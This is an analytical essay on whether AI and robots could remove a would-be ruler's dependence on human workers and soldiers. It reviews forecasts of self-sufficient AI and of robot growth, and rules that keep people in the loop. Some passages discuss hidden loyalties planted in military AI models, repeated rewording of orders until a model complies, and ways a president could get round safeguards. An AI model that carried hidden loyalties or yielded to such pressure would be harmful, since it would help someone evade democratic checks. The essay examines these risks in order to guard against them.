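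Democracies have good reasons to make their own magnets and chips, but self-sufficiency would remove one obstacle for anyone who later seized their governments. A president can threaten foreign suppliers but cannot arrest them. An American president who depends on chips from Taiwan needs the consent of a government with its own army, whereas if the same chips were made in Arizona, he would need the cooperation of engineers whom his police could arrest.

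## How long until machines can build and maintain themselves

The engineers in Arizona, like the technicians, electricians and soldiers of earlier sections, would lose their leverage over a ruler once machines could do their work. The end point of that process is self-sufficient AI: AI systems that could maintain and expand themselves, including their hardware and energy supply, without any human help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed it as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 because she finds "artificial general intelligence" too vague to forecast. If a plague killed everyone, self-sufficient AI would have to keep the power stations running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, print new chips and put up buildings to house them.

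A ruler could manage with much less than full self-sufficiency. He can buy from abroad, use up stocks and force some people to work, and he doesn't need to be able to survive without anyone else. Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and the same could be true of a person who controls AI systems. Physical dependence would therefore end by the time machines are self-sufficient at the latest, and a ruler's need for people could become manageable years earlier.

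### Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist by early 2036. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

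They disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks poor control limits them more than poor hardware, as it did with self-driving cars. Since AI is improving quickly, and companies now train robots by having them imitate people and learn from trial and error, she expects control to improve quickly too. She also expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time. Demand for AI chips already exceeds what TSMC can make, so anyone who could automate more of a fab would profit. In her newsletter she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once machines could do the work.

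Lee's doubts come from watching robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University, where small wheeled robots delivered lunch along the pavements and seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still have no such robots, and Lee suspects the reason is repairs and thin profits more than missing technology. He also thinks a robot's body is a harder problem than Cotra allows. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut. A person can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. Even after someone builds a robot with every human ability, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

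The evidence about hands favours Cotra. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthesis made of two rigid hooks. These examples show that clumsy hands can do skilled work under skilled control. But skilled control does not stop elbow motors from wearing out, so Lee's point about repair still needs an answer.

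They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on what those workers know, because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her first point assumes that the workers will have cooperated, which they may do for wages without thinking about who might later control the AI.

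### What the robots of late 2026 can do

Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would settle the question, and both would watch the number of humanoid robots. Lee would also watch their price and how easily people can repair them, and he says a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would suggest he is wrong. If robots improved quickly but few were humanoid, he would expect people to stay essential, because firms would pair cheap specialised machines with people who carry parts to them. Cotra would count either kind of robot as progress, so long as machines took over more of the steps in making chips and power. She would also like a graph of how robot hands are improving. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would move her forecast later.

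| What to watch | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robots sold | About 7,000 in 2025 for industry and services |
| Price | From about $13,500 for a child-sized model to $150,000 |
| Time between repairs | Few public figures, mostly from makers |
| Dexterity | Can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes |
| Share of chip and power work that machines do | Nobody has mapped it |
| People needed to keep today's AI running | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess |

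Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. Factories had about 5 million of them in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects steady rather than explosive growth, with installations rising from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. Most of these machines do one thing in one place. Of the new ones, 59 per cent move parts or load other machines and 16 per cent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*.

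The federation counted humanoids for the first time this year. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* reports that many of the 7,000 sold were not doing productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to generate training data for AI. Carmakers were testing them in single or sometimes double digits per plant. Boston Dynamics has not yet deployed its humanoid, Atlas, at scale and remains unprofitable, according to DCNews' Romanian report *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*.

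One of the few published measures of humanoid endurance comes from the American company Figure. It reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had run for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months at a BMW plant, loading metal parts for welding, and that the forearm failed most often. One full-time employee would have worked more hours in that time. The company chose what to publish, and it has since built a newer model.

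Forecast sales of humanoid robots are much higher than sales so far. Bank of America expects 90,000 humanoids to ship in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, The Business Times reports. That implies a doubling about every 13 months. If the same pace continued after 2030 and no robots broke, the world would pass 100 million of them during 2036, roughly the date of Cotra's forecast. So if the bank is right and the robots can do the work, the number of robots does not rule out her forecast. But the market barely exists yet, and the bank may count robots that the federation leaves out.

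Numbers alone would not make robots self-sustaining. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a condition for that. In their model, robots that help to build robots can increase without outside help only if

P = r ÷ δ × (a feedback term) > 1,

where *r* is the number of new robots that one robot's work yields per year and *δ* is the share of robots that wear out per year. The feedback term covers any gain in productivity as the stock grows, and it is close to 1 at the start. If a robot's work yields one new robot a year, the robot has to last more than a year. If it lasts a week, as in Lee's example of the failing elbow motor, its work has to yield more than 52 a year. Repair costs therefore belong in the condition for self-sufficiency itself. No data exist with which to estimate *r*, since people run all the factories that make humanoids today,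 and Zaccone and colleagues treat that part of their model as hypothetical.

### Working with an earpiece

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 article by Davidson and Hadshar, divides the automation of physical work into three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots run factories without human workers, including the factories that make robots. Finally, in the nanotechnology stage, machines about the size of bacteria build things from the atoms up. The stages overlap, and Davidson and Hadshar say that people could decide to stop at any of them.

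In the first stage, AI systems have taken over planning and management, but people remain essential. Workers wear phones or other sensors that the systems use to monitor and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output rises tenfold at this stage. They assume that average workers come closer to matching the best ones, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as their colleagues in the same firm, and that office workers move into manual jobs because nobody will pay for their cognitive work any more.

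A line worker's four-year apprenticeship would then give her much less leverage, because an untrained person taking instructions through an earpiece might be ready to replace her within days. Suppose a utility needs 50 people, and 99 per cent of those it asks refuse. If only 500 people have the skill, five agree to work and the grid fails. If 50,000 people can follow instructions, 500 agree. Davidson and Hadshar note that wages for manual work might rise at this stage, but might also become more equal, because AI direction would make workers easier to substitute for one another.

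The earpiece also makes it harder to organise. It can record who talks to whom and who works slowly, and a person who receives one instruction at a time may not learn what the work is for. But a ruler would still need very many people, and they could all refuse at once even if none of them had special skills. They would also share a grievance, since they would all take orders from the same machine. Lee hopes people would not put up with it.

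Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain a sizeable AI population. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the last awkward 1 per cent of each job is scattered over the world. For example, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, and somebody else has to climb a particular telegraph pole. If Lee is right, many of those people live under other governments, and a ruler can't send his police to fetch them. Cotra recognises the danger if her lower estimate is right, since once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough.

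### How fast robots could multiply

Once robots can do the physical work, the speed at which they can build more robots determines how long the remaining dependence on humans lasts. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this speed in two ways, assuming today's hardware and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

They start from American factories, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using physical capital worth about $5.4 trillion. If all that output went into more factories and machines, the stock would double in

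5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years.

The figure leaves out the cost of human labour, which makes it too short, but it also leaves out the gains from running day and night, which would shorten it. The estimate then assumes that better management by AI would make the equipment two to four times as productive, which brings the answer to a year or less. Most of the optimism comes from this assumed gain, which nobody has measured.

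For comparison, they give a simplified estimate of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. They explain that this is too simple because it leaves out the extra cost of expanding production quickly. A manufacturer normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output, but if robots are to double in one year, each new factory has to pay for itself in that year, which makes this part of the cost ten times higher. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it in a year or two. These extra costs fade at a doubling time of around two years, and cheaper AI labour might halve that time.

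The two methods agree on about a year, but both assume that AI makes everything cheaper and better run, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The article is also inconsistent, giving "on the order of a year" in its main text and "a few years" at the end of its appendix. The longer figure seems safer because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which all had eager buyers, doubled roughly every two years.

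*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason why growth might be faster than robots' own earnings could fund. If robots paid for themselves within six months, outside investors would rush to fund more, and only the speed of construction would limit the number of robots.

The difference between a first doubling time of one year and a few years grows over time, because making more of something usually makes it cheaper. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar guess that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. In the middle case of three doublings, starting at one doubling a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The total approaches six years, by which time physical limits have taken over and the formula no longer applies. If the first doubling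 takes three years instead, the total approaches 18 years.

They look to animals for those limits. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so they think robots might eventually do the same. Nanotechnology would come at that stage, because small things are quicker to build. It would free a ruler from relying on mines and fabs as well as workers, but analogies with insects don't show when it would arrive. Cotra accepts that something similar could arrive *before* capable robots. An AI in a data centre could direct people in laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades of new science. If Cotra's route worked, a ruler could stop depending on factory workers without the visible build-up of robots that Cotra and Lee both propose to watch for.

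### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used a more careful method to estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. He started with the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He combined these with data on what equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output, a quantity that the mathematician John von Neumann first worked out.

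Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which $100 of machines make $90 of goods a year. Production uses up $20 of those goods as materials, and another $10 replaces worn-out machines. That leaves $60 for new machines, so the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months. Binder does the same calculation for all industries together, and the doubling time depends on their mix. The fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings, and few consumer goods.

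*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts behind his August article, adds the complications one at a time. These are his figures for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI cost nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each and AI needs computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
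| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Equipment takes a month to start work and buildings six | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on how quickly output doubles. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would double in about a year and a half at this intensity. The most important factor is how much people consume, which depends on politics as well as on machines.

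Today's economy does not have that fast-growing mixture. The second post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how long the change would take. Binder uses electricity as his main measure because everything needs it. Electricity output would take four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. In his August article, he adds that more people might work in factories during the boom, because investors would be bidding for every construction worker they could find.

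A ruler might try to shorten this time by holding down consumption. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in such a race. If Binder's model is right, forced saving alone would give them little advantage. When new capital takes half a year to start working, raising the savings rate from 30 to 50 per cent brings the first doubling forward from 5.3 years to 4.3. Saving more than about 70 per cent doesn't speed it up further, because factories can't absorb the money.

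These estimates all start from the day machines can do every job in production. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder similarly says that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

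Jones and Tonetti project that automation will raise American output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060, because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. These projections are as preliminary as their historical estimates. Binder answers that workers whom machines replace elsewhere can move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That seems right about output, but it would weaken workers' leverage. Until production had grown that much, the remaining tasks would have many more applicants than jobs, and anyone who refused to do them would be easy to replace unless the work took rare skill.

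Chipmaking may depend on rare human skill for longer than any other industry. When readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chipmaking would be the main bottleneck, Binder replied that he doubted it but had not investigated in detail. The tables in his second post include chip fabs in a larger sector, so they can't easily show the effect of a monopoly such as ASML's or of the years it takes to learn to achieve good yields.

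### The gap between mental and physical automation

If AI takes over mental work before physical work, the gap between the two is roughly the period when a ruler no longer needs engineers and officials but still needs electricians and chip makers. Partial automation as a whole lasts longer, since it has already begun. Few forecasters give dates for both, and those who do define the two milestones differently.

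The best-known survey doesn't help estimate when machines could build and maintain themselves. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Because both questions cover mental and physical work, the 69-year gap between the answers doesn't measure how much longer physical work would take to automate. The questions describe almost the same event, so most of the gap probably comes from the wording.

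Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus come closer to measuring the gap between AI that can do mental work and machines that can build and maintain themselves. One asks when a single AI system will pass a set of mental tests, including a conversation test and a university entrance exam. The other also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. Since 2025 the median forecasts for the two have been roughly four to six years apart. Running a power station is much harder than assembling a model car, so if the forecasters are right, the true gap is probably longer.

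*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* contains a numerical example with a far longer gap. Mental work becomes automatic after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power, which grows by about 22 per cent a year. The gap is then

ln(10⁷) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 81 years.

If computing power doubled every year instead, it would take 23 years. The ten million is an illustrative assumption, and it would be far smaller if a robot learned to use its hands as efficiently as people do.

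| Basis | Gap |
|---|---|
| Binder, if AI that can do all remote work can also run robots | 4 to 5 years of building, to double electricity output |
| Metaculus, for a light physical task | 4 to 6 years |
| Lee, from AI that directs people to robots that replace them | 10 years or more |
| *Moravec's Paradox*, with computing power doubling yearly | 23 years |
| *Moravec's Paradox*, as published | 81 years |

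Cotra is hard to place in the table because she expects machines to take over both kinds of work at about the same time, which implies a gap of a few years at most. Five to fifteen years seems a reasonable middle guess, but it rests on a few people's judgement and two models that were not meant as forecasts.

### Why an average misleads

An average gap can look comfortable even if a short one is more likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally probable.

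| Future | Mental work automated | Physical work automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2029 | 2031 | 2 years |
| Slow robots | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years |
| Late but sudden | 2060 | 2062 | 2 years |

Across the three futures, the median dates for mental work and physical work are 2035 and 2060, which are 25 years apart. But the gap between the two dates within each future averages about 10 years, and in two of the three futures it is only two years. Anyone who subtracts one published median from another, as one has to with the Metaculus questions, can mistake the result for the typical gap without noticing.

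The short gaps matter most because a ruler's reserves could cover them. In the example, a president with three years of spare parts and fuel would hold out until full automation in two of the three futures. An extra 20 years in the slow future would not help people living in the other two. Short gaps also tend to come with rapid general progress, which would leave legislatures, courts and unions less time to respond.

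A ruler can also choose when to act, so in the slow future he might wait 20 years or give up the idea. The gaps people face after a seizure of power would therefore tend to be shorter than those forecasters expect today. He could still misjudge the timing, as Lee did with the lunch robots, and find that he needed the electricians for another decade.

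## Laws and contracts that keep people involved

Even if machines could do everything, the law might still stop a president from using them without people. Governments, armies and trade unions already have rules that keep people involved in work that machines can do or may soon be able to do. If a ruler's remaining dependence on people protects anyone, legislators could prolong it by writing more such rules.

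The rules take three forms, which would affect a president with police drones in different ways.

1. A person must approve. This arrangement is called a human in the loop, and under it a drone could not fire until an officer agreed.
2. A minimum number of people must do the work. Every patrol might need two officers, even if the drones could fly themselves.
3. Several independent people or bodies must agree. The drones might stay locked until a judge and the city's mayor had both released them.

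Requiring one person's approval gives the least protection, since the president can keep asking until somebody agrees. Requiring a minimum crew means he needs thousands of people who are hard to replace quickly, but they all take orders from him. Requiring approval from a judge and a mayor involves only two people, but he did not choose them and cannot dismiss them.

These rules can require people even where the work itself does not need them. American railways agreed in 1937 to keep firemen on many diesel locomotives, which had no fire to tend. In 1963 an arbitration board set up by Congress let the railways abolish about 90 per cent of these jobs on freight trains and in yards, and the trains kept running. A rule can create a bottleneck, one of the five conditions for leverage, but only while someone can make the ruler obey it.

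### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The best-known rule of this kind is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention once activated, and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment beforehand, when deciding where to send the weapon. This is looser than the account of a defence official who told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

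A US defence department directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before full development and again before use. The review does not cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or supervised defences against sudden attacks such as missile strikes. The directive also does not apply to unarmed surveillance drones or cyber weapons. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

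The directive's stated aim is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that commanders did not intend. If a commander deliberately used a drone to fire on protesters, the attack would break other rules but would not count as such a failure. The president can also dismiss the three reviewers at any time, so they are not independent of him.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This gave the directive its first fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists the 2023 version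 as the latest.

Even critics of a quick rewrite of the directive treat it as a safety rule. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, harm to foreign civilians and enemy manipulation of hastily fielded weapons, any of which might lead the United States to lose access to foreign bases. He did not ask about the weapons being used against Americans.

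A Senate committee has proposed putting the human-judgment requirement and the review into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would also require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keeps records of how it chose its targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also urges the Pentagon to make the most of such weapons. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and its prospects were uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A president can rescind a directive alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute, so the change would matter even if the wording stayed the same.

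Rules also need staff to carry them out. In October 2026 Congress's auditors reported on ten military AI projects that were supposed to follow a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not match the memo's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

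Domestic security agencies have even more discretion. The Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI directive, including prohibitions, as long as the exception is lawful, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive still forbids arrests and searches based on AI output alone, but the officer could now waive that ban unless a law or government-wide policy also required it.

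### Who has to agree to a nuclear launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. In a 2022 policy review, the government promised to keep people involved in every step critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would write a similar ban on AI launch decisions into American law.

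Lower in the chain of command, the two-person rule requires two officers in a launch centre to act together to fire a missile, and normally a second crew elsewhere must do the same. This prevents one rogue officer from starting a war and strengthens the president's control over the weapons. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

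A different arrangement did restrain governments. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, and each launch needed two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American officer. Neither officer could give orders to the other. The equipment itself required both keys, so a government that wanted to launch alone would have had to seize the other key or rewire the missile.

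Independence within a single armed force can matter too. In October 1962, as American ships harassed a Soviet submarine near Cuba, its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Accounts differ, but in most of them the captain needed Arkhipov's consent.

### Rules meant for safety, fairness and jobs

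Most other rules that keep people involved have nothing to do with rulers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to constraining them. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI systems. When software identifies someone by face or another bodily feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But the Act's exceptions apply to the agencies that a would-be ruler would most want to use. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, border and asylum work where lawmakers think it disproportionate, and the Act does not cover military or national security uses.

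UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014. They work by consensus, so any one country can block a treaty. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, but the talks have not produced one. The Congressional Research Service notes that countries still have no agreed definition of these weapons.

| Rule | What people have to do | Status in late 2026 | Main purpose |
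|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, review new autonomous weapons | President has ordered a rewrite | Prevent attacks commanders did not intend |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Decide on and carry out a launch | Policy, with a statute proposed | Prevent accidental nuclear war |
| Two-person rule | Launch missiles in pairs | In force | Stop a rogue officer |
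| Thor missiles in Britain | Turn keys held by two governments | Ended in 1963 | Stop either government acting alone |
| UN talks | Nothing yet | No treaty | Protect civilians |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee high-risk AI, confirm matches in pairs | Postponed to December 2027 or later | Safety and individual rights |
| California's 2026 law on firing | Take part in decisions to dismiss workers | Passed, after a veto of an earlier bill in 2025 | Fair treatment of workers |
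| US East Coast port contract | Work with all port machinery | In force until September 2030 | Jobs |
| US train-crew rule | Run most trains with at least two people | Federal rule since 2024 | Safety, and jobs for the unions that backed it |

Of the examples in the table, only the Thor keys were meant to limit what a government could do, but a rule written for another purpose can have the same effect. The East Coast port contract bans machinery that works without human involvement, and employers who add semi-automated cranes reportedly have to hire a worker for each one. Some 45,000 dockworkers shut the ports for three days in October 2024, and the contract preserves their ability to do so again. California's law would do much less, since one manager could sign hundreds of dismissals that an AI had recommended.

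The two-person train-crew rule shows how much such laws depend on who is in office. American regulators proposed it in 2016, partly because a train parked by its lone operator had rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Canada, in 2013 and killed 47 people. They dropped it in 2019 under Trump and adopted it in 2024 under Biden.

### What Forethought proposes

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* is unusual in proposing such rules as a check on power. It repeats the concern that AI could replace the officials and soldiers who would refuse unlawful orders, and adds that even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one that does exactly what its user wants, would be catastrophic if the user were staging a coup.

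The article suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, requiring several parties to authorise its use, and geofencing weapons so that they do not work in certain places. These limits are meant to make the weapons harder to use against domestic opponents. The article also proposes "law-following AI", which would obey the law as well as its instructions and might at least refuse to help undermine the constitution.

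Other proposals would let outsiders see what a government does with AI. Agencies would log all their AI use and keep the logs as official records. Software would pass suspicious cases to a court or a congressional committee, and whistleblowers in national security jobs could talk to Congress. The article notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they create records automatically. But somebody has to read those records. A warning is also far more useful if it goes to a committee run by the opposition than to an official the president appointed.

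The article favors measures that protect democracy without greatly slowing AI adoption, since a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. It leaves open how large a force one person may command and which parties would have to agree.

### Human involvement and its alternatives

An AI that refuses unlawful orders would never tire or fear for its family. But drones that run the same model would nearly all make the same decision, whereas soldiers decide individually. If there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody has tampered with the model's training, there is a 90 per cent chance that every drone refuses and a 10 per cent chance that none does. The president could also try many wordings of an order in private until the model obeyed, which he could not safely do with colonels.

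A serious argument against letting developers build in such refusals is that an unelected private company could paralyse an army in wartime. The White House memorandum therefore requires that no company be able to disable or degrade military AI, or change it significantly without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A refusal defined by Congress in law and open to interpretation by courts would answer the objection about unelected companies. It would also be much harder to write, because the model would have to judge legality in a crisis with whatever information its user chose to give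 it.

The memorandum also orders agencies to use models from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for military AI. Davidson and colleagues want to prevent a company from hiding a loyalty to its chief executive in every weapon an army owns, while the White House wants to avoid dependence on any one company. Using several suppliers gives some protection against a chief executive, but it also helps a president, because a government with three suppliers can replace one that refuses. With three equal suppliers, one secretly disloyal company would still control a third of the machines, far more than the 10 per cent that Davidson thinks could win if the rest stood idle.

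Limits on how much one person commands work more like a minimum crew requirement. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 drones, and the law divides 10,000 equally among 100 commanders, so the president needs ten willing commanders. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that at least ten are willing is about 3 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is over 99 per cent, but the president still has to find the willing ones, and the limit protects mainly by forcing him to reveal his plan as he looks for them. He would have to ask about 50 commanders, and about 40 would refuse. If each refuser had a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody did would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent.

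The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The president can create the command and notify Congress afterwards, within 60 days, but the Senate has to confirm its commander (Greenberg Traurig, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The army, navy and other services would apparently keep most of the money and purchasing, and one general would not control every drone under the plan. But the Pentagon designed the plan for speed, and the published version does not limit how much force one person may direct.

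| Safeguard | What it makes a president do | How he might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves | Find a willing approver | Replace people until one agrees |
| Minimum crew | Keep many people cooperating | Recruit loyalists, waive the rule |
| Independent bodies agree | Persuade people he did not appoint | Ignore them, if no physical lock stops him |
| AI that refuses | Deceive, retrain or replace the model | Use a supplier without such limits |
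| Several suppliers | Very little | Drop any supplier that objects |
| Limits on command | Recruit many commanders in secret | Change the limits first |

The measures have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. A commander who must approve a strike can be wrong or frightened, and a model that refuses on legal grounds would at least give him a reason to stop and ask.

### When approval becomes routine

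The most common objection to human approval is that people stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that usually warned of problems. When the computer failed to warn them, the students using it noticed only about 59 per cent of the problems, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

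In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss what the computer had failed to flag and to follow its advice when it was wrong. Training stopped people from following bad advice more often than it helped them notice what the computer had failed to flag.

Officials outside laboratories behave in similar ways. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they got. Clerks could overrule it, and did so in about 0.6 per cent of cases. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published accounts from Israeli intelligence officers, who said that some of them had spent about 20 seconds approving each human target that a system called Lavender suggested, although they believed it was wrong about a tenth of the time. The Israeli army disputed this account.

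The evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch participants, including civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no general tendency to trust the algorithm more. But people without that tendency may still approve too much when they have 20 seconds for each case.

These studies measure whether people catch mistakes, which is not quite what matters in a coup. An officer who misses an error in a list of 200 names might still notice that they are all judges. Human approval probably protects better against a single shocking order than against thousands of ordinary ones, each slightly worse than the last, so a ruler who understood this would split a shocking order into many smaller ones.

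Airports keep baggage screeners alert by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray pictures, and an army could plant false targets to do the same for the people who approve targets. The rules could also limit how many cases one person approves in an hour. However, a ruler could use planted cases to find out who refuses unlawful orders and then move those people elsewhere.

Approval rules can also protect against dangers their writers did not have in mind. Since September 2026, a person has had to review and approve AI-written changes to security-critical or safety-critical Pentagon software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon was concerned about bugs and security holes, but the same review could catch a hidden loyalty if the reviewer understood the code.

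### Loyalists, rivals and repeal

A ruler can obey every rule about human involvement and still fill the posts with loyalists. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Hegseth, the defence secretary, moved to replace the most senior military lawyers, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Such changes are within a president's powers. A check that relies on only a few people depends on who can appoint and remove them. A useful rule might require consent from one person in each of two branches, or from one in the national government and one in a state.

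The objection that these rules help foreign rivals is strongest where speed decides battles. If a ship's crew has ten seconds to stop a missile and getting a second person's approval takes thirty, the missile will hit before they can fire. Directive 3000.09 already allows for this by exempting human-supervised defensive weapons from its senior review. Speed matters far less when a government wants to use armed drones in its own cities, and foreign enemies gain little if the police need two signatures and a judge's approval. The rules that would do most to stop a coup are therefore among those that weaken national defence least. This assumes that designers can keep weapons built for war from working at home, but a president could order them to remove the geofence that blocks domestic use.

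The hardest problem is repeal, and Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They give three reasons to adopt them anyway. First, a leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as government oversight and limits that a supplier enforces technically. Second, others are harder to drop once they work well and people understand why they exist. Third, a leader may never think of seizing power unless an easy opportunity appears.

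The first reason has weakened since they wrote. The June memorandum set out to end limits enforced by suppliers, and agencies can grant exceptions for at most a year at a time. The second and third reasons still seem sound. Repeal also takes time and usually happens in public. If a president scraps the rule that police drones need human crews, he reveals his intentions while he still has those crews, and the people best placed to resist find out before machines replace them. An emergency decree on the night of a coup would give much less warning, so a rule protects best when dropping it requires new equipment as well as a legal change.

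### Trading temporary power for lasting rules

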